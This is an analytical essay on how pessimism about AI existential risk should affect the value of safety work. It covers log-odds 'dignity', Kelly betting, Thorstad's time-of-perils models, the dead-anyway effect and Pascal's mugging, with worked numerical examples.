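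When any one of many independent attempts would be enough, effort instead achieves most when failure is likely. If each project has a 1% chance of solving the whole problem, the first adds one percentage point to the chance of success. The seventieth adds half a point, because there is a 50% chance that an earlier project has already succeeded.

Hazem's assumption that each doubling of research removes 5% of the remaining risk belongs to this family. The table compares it with a logistic curve on which a doubling has the same effect when the risk is 50%.

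| Chance of survival | Points added by a doubling that removes 5% of the risk | Points added on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The choice between these rules hardly matters if someone's estimate of survival is in the middle of the range, but it changes the result by a factor of almost 500 if they put survival at 0.1%. The 5% rule is hard to combine with such extreme pessimism. Under that rule, starting from 0.1%, a single doubling of the field would raise the chance of survival fiftyfold, so anyone who believed this would need to explain why they expected no doubling.

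A pessimist's reasons for pessimism can help her judge how much more effort would achieve. If she thinks the problem is probably lost because hardly anyone has tried the promising approaches, each new attempt may add a lot. If she thinks current research falls far short of what the problem requires, the logistic curve is closer to her view, and she should expect less from one more project. If she is pessimistic because too many things have to go right, she should look for the parts everyone else is neglecting.

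### The "Death With Dignity" post

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, with a title that described "Death With Dignity" as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that humanity's chances of surviving AI were at the very bottom of the logistic success curve, where even doubling them takes them "from 0% to 0%" after rounding. People find it hard to work for a change like that, so he proposed measuring progress in log odds, which he called dignity. A project that doubles the chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, however small the chance was.

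The post's date and form left readers unsure how seriously to take it. It ends with questions and answers, and in the last of these an imagined reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!", and adds that it is a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever got so desperate. A colleague later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed, that only the title and this final answer were jokes. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, supports that reading. It reports first-hand that Yudkowsky had said nearly all of the same things on other days, and points to conversations from late 2021 in which he often talked about dying with dignity.

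MIRI had not adopted extreme pessimism as a policy. The same colleague reported that five of its researchers had answered a survey about a year earlier, putting the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. All five count as pessimists, but their estimates fall at very different points on the curve. One more bit raises the chance of survival from 30% to 46% for someone at 70%, but only from 2% to 3.9% for someone at 98%, about an eighth of the gain.

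Many readers rejected Yudkowsky's estimate. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a criticism of his forecasting record that its author decided to publish after this post, describes the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon as wrong, and as very damaging if widely adopted. But a reader can reject the estimate and still value actions by log odds. One commenter disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and put the risk at 20%, where he supposed Yudkowsky would say 99%, but still liked the idea.

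He asked readers to imagine a major theoretical breakthrough that might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. This cuts his estimate in half and Yudkowsky's by only about a hundredth, but the log odds of survival rise by similar amounts, 1.2 bits for him and 1.0 for Yudkowsky. By that measure, they nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helps and disagree mainly about how high the risk was to begin with. Another commenter compared them to survivors of a plane crash who have to swim west to reach land. The survivors can agree on how far they have swum even if an optimist thinks the shore is a few miles off and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand.

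Even so, Yudkowsky and the commenter who puts the risk at 20% would be right to disagree about how much to give up for the breakthrough, because it raises one of their estimates of survival by ten percentage points and the other by only one.

Yudkowsky had a practical reason for wanting a unit, log odds, that does not shrink when success is unlikely. According to *MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, when they could be doing whatever has the best chance. The post's emotional advice and its warning against assuming that one's own plan will work address the same problem. This reason does not settle whether log odds are also a sensible thing to maximise.

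### Why log odds make a poor goal

One commenter argued that they are not, because maximising expected log odds is an incoherent goal. Imagine a fair coin that decides whether humanity's chance of survival will be 0.1% or 1%. The overall chance is the average, 0.55%, so the coin is better than a sure 0.5%. But the log odds are −10.0 bits for 0.1% and −6.6 bits for 1%, which average −8.3, while the log odds for a sure 0.5% are −7.6. Someone who maximises average log odds would therefore choose the sure 0.5%. She would prefer any sure chance above 0.32% to the coin.

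Her ranking also depends on when she calculates the log odds. If she calculates them before the coin lands, using the overall chance of 0.55%, she gets −7.5 bits and prefers the coin. If she calculates them for each result and then averages, she prefers the sure 0.5%. Giving the same gamble two different values conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk, which require a person to value two gambles equally if they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

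The practical danger is that she would avoid finding things out. Suppose she thinks survival is equally likely to be a 0.1% or a 1% prospect, and a test would tell her which. Merely taking the test lowers her expected log odds by 0.8 bits, as if it had reduced humanity's odds by more than 40%. Now suppose the result would also help her to choose better projects, and so raise the odds of survival by 70% whichever answer she got. That would lift the overall chance from 0.55% to 0.93%. She would still refuse, because a 70% rise in the odds is worth only 0.77 bits. (When survival is more likely than not, the bias runs the other way, and she would pay for information that was no use to her.)

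Another commenter noted that a unit of measurement need not be a goal. A person can count her wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally, and can likewise count progress in bits without trying to maximise the expected number of bits. This answers the objection if log odds only describe what a project has achieved, but it doesn't explain how they would help someone choose between projects with uncertain results.

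### The bankroll reply

One reply to the objection was that log odds are a good guide to short-term decisions, while the long-term goal is the absolute probability of survival. Log odds, on this view, are like the logarithm of a gambler's money. A gambler who expects to make many more bets should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling his money, even though the bet has a positive expected value, because a loss would leave him with nothing to bet later. He does better to stake a fraction of his money each time.

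The mathematics goes back to Daniel Bernoulli and, in its modern form, to John Kelly's work of 1956. *The Kelly Criterion* gives the example of a gambler with $100 who can bet 300 times on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If he bets $1 on heads every time, he can expect to win $60. If he follows Kelly and maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth, he bets a fifth of his money each time, and with the expected 180 heads he finishes with about $42,000. If he bets everything every time, his expected wealth is far higher, but he loses everything unless all 300 flips land heads, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁶⁶.

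To see how this might carry over, suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and people have ten rounds in which to improve it. In each round they can choose a safe project, which doubles the odds, or a risky one, which has a 50% chance of multiplying the odds by five and a 50% chance of making survival impossible. If there were only one round, the risky project would be better, since it gives a 0.25% chance of survival, compared with 0.2% for the safe one. But ten safe projects raise the chance to 51%, while ten risky ones leave it at about 0.1%. People who maximized the probability of survival one round at a time would start with the risky project and do much worse than if they had always chosen the safe one. People who maximized expected log odds would choose the safe project every time, as would people who planned all ten rounds to maximize the final probability.

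The reply gives three conditions for such a policy: more chances to gain log odds in future, no chances to add a large lump of probability all at once, and opportunities that continue until returns diminish near the top of the curve. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* includes an exchange about whether Kelly's rule is right for everybody who faces repeated bets. The rule gives the fastest long-term growth, but it maximises expected utility only for somebody whose utility is the logarithm of his wealth, however many bets there are.

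*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* describes the standard derivation of the Kelly criterion, in which a gambler who will see 100 flips of a fair coin picks the best strategy for exactly 50 heads and 50 tails. If heads triples his stake, that strategy is to bet a quarter of his money on each flip. The derivation leaves out the very rare run of 100 heads, which is worth more than all other outcomes combined to someone who values every dollar equally.

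The same criticism does not apply to the bankroll reply, even though the value of a probability is also proportional to its size, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. That limit makes caution sensible here. In the example above, ten successful risky projects would multiply the odds by almost ten million, but the ten doublings already bring the probability to 51%, so nearly all of the extra multiplication is wasted.

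Even with a ceiling, caution can be a mistake if there is no safe way to make progress. Suppose a man has one gold coin, a village has 1,024 people who need treatment, and each coin treats one of them. If he can only bet everything he has, at double or nothing with a 51% chance of winning, he should keep betting until he can treat everybody or has nothing left. Each villager's chance of treatment then rises from one in 1,024 to about one in 840. If he maximised expected log wealth instead, he would not bet.

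A more basic objection to the bankroll reply came up in the discussion that followed. Conservation of expected evidence requires a person's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If she expected ten rounds of safe doublings, she should put survival at 51% now. If she puts it at 0.1%, and ten such rounds would raise it to 51%, she can give those rounds at most about a 0.2% chance of happening. So she can't be that pessimistic and also expect to move up from the bottom of the curve one doubling at a time.

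The commenter who raised this conceded that it was abstract and that a more concrete causal model might not reflect it. I think the analogy can be saved, because a bankroll is the money a gambler has now, not a forecast of what he will finish with. The matching quantity for AI risk would be humanity's chance of survival if all safety work stopped today, which people can raise step by step without contradicting themselves. But Yudkowsky and others normally give forecasts that take account of future work, and nobody has published a separate estimate of this chance that a researcher could use to judge how much room for progress remains.

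### Not knowing one's place on the curve

The discussion so far has assumed that the pessimist knows where humanity stands, but few people can know this. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes a wide spectrum of how difficult it could be. Alignment might take a project like the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money, or, at the far end of the spectrum, it might be impossible. The article attributes much of the disagreement among experts about AI risk to their different views of where alignment falls on this spectrum.

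Suppose the researcher is 90% confident in a gloomy model, in which the chance of survival is 0.1%, and gives the other 10% of her confidence to a hopeful model, in which it is 30%. Her overall chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. One more bit would have the following effect:

| Model | Her confidence in it | Survival before and after one bit | Contribution to the expected gain |
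|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 90% | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.09 points |
| Hopeful | 10% | 30% → 46.2% | 1.62 points |

The expected gain is 1.7 percentage points, which is 17 times what she could expect if she were certain of the gloomy model. About 95% of the gain comes from the model she thinks is probably wrong. Putting her overall figure of 3.1% straight into the curve would give 2.9 points, which is too high, so she has to calculate the gain for each model separately.

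The hopeful model would matter even if she gave it far less than a 10% chance of being right. At 0.6%, it already provides half of the expected gain. She could safely ignore it only if she were well over 99% sure that the gloomy model was right, and forecasts about a technology that nobody has built yet rarely deserve that much confidence. But she needs some reason to take the hopeful model seriously, because anyone can invent a model in which their own work looks important.

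Two people who both expect to fail may therefore have good reason to choose different work. If the researcher is certain that the chance of survival is 0.1%, she should look for projects that would help in the situation she expects, but if she is unsure, she should give much more weight to projects that would help if she turned out to be wrong. Suppose one project adds one bit only if her gloomy model is true, and another adds one bit only if her hopeful model is true. The first project looks nine times as good when she averages the bits over the two models, but the second adds 18 times as much to the expected chance of survival.

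One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made this point without the numbers. A person who cares about the probability of survival has reason to favour actions that pay off if her model is wrong and humanity is nearer the middle of the curve. The extra value of being near the middle disappears if she cares about log odds instead. She can avoid this mistake by averaging the probabilities before any conversion to log odds.

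### When to work hardest

In the post, Yudkowsky says that he fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, where the curve is steep, and that he was now trying somewhat less hard. If the curve is right, this was reasonable given what he believed, because a small amount of work achieves about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% and so can justify about 25 times the sacrifice.

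If effort adds up in log odds, a bit from 2010 and a bit from 2022 raise the final odds by the same proportion, even though he was more hopeful in 2010. If survival really stands near 1%, each was worth about one percentage point, and he overestimated the first bit's value at the time. A change in his estimate is a reason to change how much he works from then on, but it doesn't make one year's work more effective than another's.

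Timing can matter because the researcher may later learn which of her two models is true. If she could save her effort until then, she could work only in the hopeful case. She would keep 95% of the expected benefit and have a 90% chance of being free to do something else. A donor can come close to this by investing money and waiting, but a researcher can't store her working years. If she waits, she may lack the skills she needs when the evidence arrives, or the dangerous systems may arrive first.

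Events after the post show that an estimate can change for reasons outside technical research. MIRI later wrote that the release of ChatGPT and the public discussion that followed provided "a glimmer of hope", because governments now seemed more likely to restrict the development of AI systems smarter than humans. In 2023 it changed its strategy and made policy one of its three objectives. Its leaders did not become optimists, and Soares still expects the worst. But they had found work that might achieve more than they had thought possible a year or two earlier, and they had an organisation ready to do it.

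## How does remaining danger change what a small reduction is worth?

A 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth the same to a pessimist as to an optimist only if the value of survival does not depend on how dangerous the world is. But someone who doubts that humanity will survive this century may expect the next one to be just as dangerous, in which case surviving this one gains little time. The philosopher David Thorstad modeled this idea in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), extending earlier work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Both that paper and its published successor, *High risk, low reward* (2023), conclude that high estimates of risk weaken the case for reducing it, although most people assume the reverse.

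### When every century is dangerous

The simplest version of the model has three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The risk of catastrophe is r in every century. And a catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

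This comes to 99 centuries' worth of value at a risk of 1%, and only 4 at a risk of 20%.

Now suppose that humanity survives the present century. It gains v for that century and then faces the same future again, so survival is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. An action that raises the chance of surviving this century by d therefore gains

d·v/r.

If the action instead removes a fraction f of this century's risk, then d is f·r and the gain is f·v, whatever r is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

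However, the value of the researcher's cut of 0.1 points depends heavily on r. At a constant risk of 1% per century, the cut is worth ten years of human existence. At 20%, it is worth six months. At 90%, it would be worth only about 40 days, because even if humanity survived this century, it would probably die out in the next.

By "pessimism", Thorstad means a risk of about 20% per century, which makes catastrophe more likely than not within four centuries. Reducing that risk might be worth more if later centuries are better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. The table shows what a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth on that assumption, in units of the present century's value.

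| Value of the Nth century | Risk of 1% per century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as this one | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0011 |
| N times as much | 10 | 0.025 | 0.0012 |
| N² times as much | 1,990 | 0.225 | 0.0015 |

If value grows over time, the cut gains far more worth for the optimist than for the pessimist, who does not expect humanity to survive to the later, more valuable centuries. The cut is worth 20 times as much at 1% risk as at 20% if value stays constant, and almost 9,000 times as much if value grows quadratically.

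Making the reduction permanent does not help much either. If the risk is 20% per century and every century has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of a century's value. Cutting it permanently by nine-tenths gains 45 centuries' worth, which is a lot, but far less than the billions of years some writers hope for.

The researcher's career still has value. Since r cannot exceed 100%, v/r is never less than v, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points is always worth at least a thousandth of the value of the present century. Such a cut still saves an expected 8 million people now living. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today may justify some work on existential risk. He disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty, because that claim depends on people who will live only if humanity also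 survives every later danger. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he lists ignoring this background risk as one of the three. The objection applies to Hazem's calculation because most of the people it counts are not yet born.

### If the danger passes

The pessimist's best response is to deny that the danger will last. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

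In the most favourable case, only the present century is dangerous, and the risk in each later century is q. Surviving this century is then worth v/q, and the researcher's cut is worth d·v/q, which again does not depend on the present risk. If q is 0.1%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points gains one century of value, and if q is 0.01%, it gains ten, whether the risk in this century is 1% or 90%.

If the perilous period lasts N centuries, humanity also has to get through the remaining N − 1 before it is safe. The gain is

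d·v × [ (1 − (1 − r)^N)/r + (1 − r)^(N−1) × (1 − q)/q ].

The first term in the brackets is the value of the perilous centuries, and the second is the value of the safe ones, discounted for the chance of not reaching them. The next table shows what a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth when the later risk is 0.1%.

| Length of the perilous period | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 90% per century |
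|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 centuries | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 centuries | 0.41 | 0.0012 |
| 10 centuries | 0.14 | 0.0011 |
| It never ends | 0.005 | 0.0011 |

If the risk is 20% per century, a small reduction in risk is worth almost thirty times as much when the danger lasts ten centuries as when it never ends. At 90%, that benefit is nearly gone if the danger lasts five centuries. The risk also has to fall very low afterward for the reduction to be worth much. In one of Thorstad's examples, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, but only 1.6 centuries if it falls to 1%.

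The researcher's 90% is an estimate for AI alone, and she probably doesn't expect the same risk to recur every century. She may believe that people will face this danger only once, when they build systems more capable than themselves and either keep control or lose it. If so, the top row of the table fits her case, provided nothing else is likely to destroy humanity afterwards.

### Will it pass?

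Thorstad uses the pessimists' own reasoning to argue against the hypothesis. Most pessimists think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Future technology will be even more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise unless people become much better at managing it.

Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that the likely improvements are too small. If a country with 5% of the world's population acted for all of humanity instead of just its own citizens, it would serve twenty times as many people. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. More patient governments would also help, but voters may not accept one much more patient than they are. These improvements could multiply one another, and Thorstad allows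 that a combination of virtues might be enough, but he objects that nobody has shown how.

He thinks the best argument is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, each extra bit of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk at any time is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of the safety sector, and ε and β are constants. If safety reduces the risk fast enough compared with how fast consumption raises it, the risk in a society that allocates its resources optimally may rise for a while and then fall towards zero.

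Thorstad has two main doubts about the model. First, it assumes that consumption causes the danger, whereas people who worry about AI or engineered diseases think that technology does. Some of the technology used for safety is also risky. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards the Earth. Second, he doubts that the world would spend optimally on safety. Safety benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay for it, and pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on existential risk.

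Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from natural causes this century at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI system able to control the Earth.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most to the researcher, which is that AI could end the perilous period. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog relies on it in *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, arguing that there is a fair chance that very advanced AI would nearly eliminate the risk of extinction. This should appeal to someone with her fears, because a system that could take control from humanity could probably also prevent others from doing so, if people could direct it. But the protection would have to be extraordinarily reliable to make the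 future astronomically long. He notes in the same article that even a risk of 0.001% per thousand years leaves only about a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years.

### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Thorstad's 2022 paper calls the hypothesis "probably false" and finds the arguments for it inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies, in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely for the expected value to be high, because even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the stakes high on average.

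Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after one dangerous century. Her cut is worth 0.005 centuries in the first case and 10 in the second. The weighted average is about 0.105 centuries, 21 times what the cut would be worth if she were certain that the danger was permanent. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility she thinks very unlikely.

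A commenter on Chappell's article objected that giving the safety hypothesis a 10% chance, like giving it a lower one, can look overconfident, because it implies that if humanity is still alive in the distant future, its chance of dying out in any particular century will probably be minute. He later withdrew the objection because the risk can fall slowly, as 1/N in the Nth century, and still give a future of infinite expected length.

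He may have conceded too much. If the risk in century N is 1/N from the second century onwards, the expected number of centuries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but very slowly. Over a billion years it adds up to about 17 centuries. With a tenth of that risk in each century, the total would be about two million. An astronomical future therefore requires the risk to start low enough as well as fall over time.

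Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that a probability of 1% needs an argument too. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everybody who ever lives will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10^−100. There are countless strong claims about the distant future, and most contradict one another, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities.

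The version of the time-of-perils hypothesis that supports the largest estimates requires the risk to be very high now, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Thorstad also warns against repeating Chappell's move. Someone who assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis, then 1% to a huge future population, and so on, divides the expected value by 100 each time.

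Chappell responded that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that the 1% was an illustration for readers whose views were close to his own. He had already made an exception for cases where an equally credible bad outcome cancels the good one, and he finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. Another commenter thought the real dispute was whether the hypothesis deserves a very low probability, and said he would probably side with Chappell if "very low" meant less than one in 10,000.

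Chappell is right that the hypothesis can still matter if it is probably false, and Thorstad is right that the figure needs support. In the example above, survival is worth 10,000 centuries if the hypothesis is true and 5 if the danger never ends, so the two possibilities add equally to the expected value of survival when the researcher's credence in the hypothesis is about one in 2,000. If she already accepts that the risk is high now, and gives each of the other three claims a 10% chance assuming the ones before it are true, her credence in the hypothesis is one in 1,000. The cut in risk is then worth about three times as much as it would be if the danger were certain never to end.

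A more extreme version, with a later risk of one in ten million per century, would matter even at a credence of one in two million. But it also claims more, so she should believe it less. Whether it adds to her total depends on which changes faster, the stakes or her credence, and that is much the same question that divided Karnofsky from his critics. (Some people would refuse to act on such small probabilities even if the total were large.)

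### Why the doomed should pay more

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, described an effect that works in the opposite direction, which they called the "dead-anyway" effect. If money is worth more to a rational person alive than dead, she will pay more for the same small cut in her risk of death when that risk starts higher, because she is less likely to live to use the money.

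Suppose she has no heirs and money is worth nothing to her after death. Let s be her chance of survival and u(w) the value to her of being alive with wealth w, and give death a value of zero. If she pays m to raise her chance of survival by d, her expected value changes from s·u(w) to (s + d)·u(w − m). The most she should pay makes the two equal:

u(w − m) = u(w) × s/(s + d).

As s falls, the fraction on the right gets smaller, so she should be willing to give up more. For small changes, the payment is roughly

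m ≈ d·u(w) / (s·u′(w)),

where u′(w) is the value of a little more money while she is alive. The benefit of the cut, d·u(w), does not depend on her starting risk. But she bears the cost only if she survives, so halving her chance of survival doubles what she should pay.

Suppose she has £100,000 and the value of being alive is proportional to the money she has left. To cut her risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, she should pay up to about £101 if the risk is 1%, £990 if it is 90%, and £50,000 if it is 99.9%. These amounts depend on the proportional rise in her chance of survival. Although that rise is a poor measure of how much good a reduction does, it is the right guide to how much of her own savings she should give up for it.

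In a Russian roulette puzzle that Pratt and Zeckhauser mention, captors force someone to play with a six-chamber revolver but let her pay to remove one bullet first. Removing a bullet lowers her chance of death by one sixth whether the gun holds one bullet or four. With four, though, she is less likely to survive to use the money she keeps, so she should be willing to pay more. If the value of surviving is proportional to the wealth she has left, she should pay up to a sixth of her money to remove the only bullet and up to a third to remove one of four. Most people would instead pay more to remove the only bullet, since that makes her completely safe.

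The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a blog post by the economist Steve Landsburg, reaches this result without any algebra. It compares removing two bullets out of two with removing one out of four, and argues that they are worth the same:

1. Removing two bullets from six chambers removes a one-in-three chance of death. So does removing the only bullet from a gun with three chambers.
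2. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the captors will shoot her at once, and otherwise she must play with the three-chamber gun. Her payment makes no difference if they shoot her, so she should offer the same amount as before.
3. A six-chamber gun with four bullets puts her in exactly this position. Three of the bullets are not for sale, and half the time one of them will kill her. The other half of the time she faces three chambers, one of which holds the bullet she could have removed.

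Since removing two bullets out of two is clearly worth more than removing one out of one, removing one out of four must be worth more as well. Several readers objected that removing one out of four lowers the risk by only 17 percentage points, compared with 33 for removing two out of two. Landsburg replied that the player pays for those 17 points with money she may not live to spend. He admits that he got the puzzle wrong at first.

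The result depends on her having nobody to leave the money to. In *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, Breyer and Felder (2002) show that the effect can reverse when people care about their heirs. A parent whose family relies on her salary may think her savings would matter more if she died than if she lived, because her family would need them to replace her salary. The evidence on what people would pay is mixed. They cite a questionnaire study in which most people offered more when their starting risk was lower, the opposite of the predicted effect.

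Human extinction fits the puzzle's assumptions better than an ordinary death does, because it would kill the heirs too. Nobody could insure against it either, since nobody would be left to pay or collect.

### Who pays, and for what?

Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that the length and quality of the life saved do not depend on the starting risk. In Thorstad's model, the length does depend on it. If the captors made their prisoner play again every week, always with four bullets, then after surviving this week she would live through only half a round more on average. Because the danger lasts, survival is worth less to her, and removing a bullet once does much less for her than if the game were never repeated. She also has little reason to keep her savings, since danger of any kind, lasting or not, lowers the value of money she is saving for afterwards.

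To combine the two effects, suppose humanity faces the same risk r in every century and can lower this century's risk by d, using resources that would otherwise be useful only to survivors. It should give up resources worth at most roughly d·v/(r(1 − r)), where v is the value of one century. For a cut of 0.1 percentage points, that limit is about 0.1 centuries' worth of value at a risk of 1%, 0.004 at 50% and 0.011 at 90%. The limit falls as the risk rises from 1% to 50%, because surviving this century leads to less future value. Above 50% it rises again, because there will probably be nobody left to use the resources humanity saves.

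Thorstad's result is the relevant one for a society deciding how much good it would do to reduce an existential risk, since it concerns what survival leads to. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a government should usually correct for the dead-anyway effect when it spends public money. A dying patient may sensibly spend all she has on a slim chance of a cure, but most of the taxpayers who would fund her treatment will survive and have other uses for the money. That reason doesn't apply to extinction, because everyone shares the risk. A society that expects to die out within decades has less reason to save for the next century, but that is no reason to neglect things people can enjoy now.

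For a person choosing a career, Thorstad's result matters to the extent that she is working for future generations. If she mainly wants to protect people now alive, later centuries hardly affect her reasons. The dead-anyway effect concerns her own sacrifices. If she expects a catastrophe before she retires, she gives up little by accepting a smaller pension to join the field. The effect doesn't reduce the loss of time with her children in the next few years, because she would have enjoyed that time whether or not the world ended later.

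## When is the chance of making a difference too small to act on?

On the logarithmic model, the next recruit to a field of 1,100 people averts about 16 microdooms, which is a 1-in-62,500 chance of deciding whether humanity survives. If only people now alive count, that is worth an expected 128,000 lives, a great deal for one career, but her work will almost certainly not change the outcome. Some people accept this arithmetic and still won't act on it, because they suspect that anyone who gives up a career for such odds would also have to give money to any stranger who promised enough in return.

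### Pascal's mugging

The stranger comes from a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published and named in 2007. In his version, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. Bostrom (2009) rewrote it as a dialogue, also called *Pascal's mugging*, in which the victim is Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal bliss makes it reasonable to believe in God.

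The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet in exchange for ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that he would keep such a promise. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, and Pascal answers that he finds the larger promise much harder to believe. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise at all, however extravagant, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Only now does the mugger name the reward, an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, and the expected return is

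10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

so he pays.

Pascal might have done better to stick to his earlier answer, that his confidence in a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows. The mugger would then gain nothing by offering more. But Pascal would have to put the chance of receiving a promised 10¹⁰⁰ days at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, and it is hard to see how he could be that sure of anything about a man he has just met.

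He could also weigh the mugger's story against equally faint possibilities, such as another stranger giving him the same reward for keeping his wallet. If he has no reason to think either story more likely, they cancel out. This reply fails once there is real evidence for one side. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger sits in a pub and wants a pint. The argument for buying him one relies on realistic, though minute, chances that everyday acts will affect the future of humanity, rather than on magic.

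### Which probability has to be large?

When people compare AI safety to Pascal's mugging, others often reply that the risk of catastrophe is 10% or more, far higher than one in 10 quadrillion. This reply gives the chance of a catastrophe, but the comparison is about the chance that one person's efforts will prevent it. A philosopher illustrated the mistake in a story published in April 2026. In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is only a minute chance that he can, but he points out that the number of people at stake is ten times the odds against him. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%.

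The 50% is correct but irrelevant to the decision, which depends on the chance that handing over the wallet changes how the coin lands. Similarly, the researcher's 90% measures the danger, which she can reduce by 16 microdooms. A high risk leaves more to prevent, but that doesn't mean she can prevent much of it.

One reader defended the usual reply by pointing out that people mostly argue about what governments or society should do. Few doubt that the United States government could lower a high risk if it tried, and the story's author agreed that the reply works in that case. But it does not work for an individual worried about her own career. She would also have to assume that if the risk is high, she personally can do a lot about it, and that assumption is too doubtful to leave unstated.

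In arguments that depend on future generations, the very small number may be a third probability, the chance that humanity will have trillions of trillions of descendants. A high risk of extinction makes that many descendants less likely. It therefore weakens such arguments, as in Thorstad's model, and in this case strengthens the comparison with Pascal.

The post that tells the coin story nevertheless argues that an ordinary person's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough to act on, because the outcome is still undecided and the post's readers are at most about four introductions away from the presidents and chief executives who could decide it. A commenter added that policy-makers are fairly easy to meet and that one conversation with them can do more than almost any other kind of work.

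These are good reasons to reject a figure like one in 10 quadrillion, but they don't establish 16 microdooms. If everybody knows 100 people and no two circles of acquaintance overlap, a president is within four steps of 100 million people. If those people shared complete control over the outcome equally, each would account for 0.01 microdooms. Someone who spends thirty years on the problem should have far more influence than the average person in that group. The estimates of a career's effect try to work out how much more, and the number of introductions between that person and a president does little to help.

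Another commenter pointed out that safety work can backfire, whereas the stranger in the alley either fixes the coin or does nothing. The author accepted this. A researcher who can't tell whether her net effect is good or bad is like Pascal when two strangers tell him opposite stories.

### Risks of one in a million

One writer, who works on existential risk himself, argues that nobody should call a chance of one in a million or higher "Pascalian", meaning too small to act on, because people routinely and sensibly act on chances of that size.

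His main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash for that reason. Airliners still have more than one engine, pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what to do if an engine stops during take-off. A pilot who skipped one rehearsal would probably come to no harm, but nobody thinks that pilots who rehearse are victims of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers also search for asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity, although the chance of a collision is only about one in a million to one in 10 million per century.

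Voting works the same way. In an election with n voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly k/n, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. With 20 million voters and a k of 2, the chance is one in 10 million. If victory for the better party is worth £100 to each of 30 million people, a vote for it is worth an expected £300 to the country and a thousandth of a penny to the voter.

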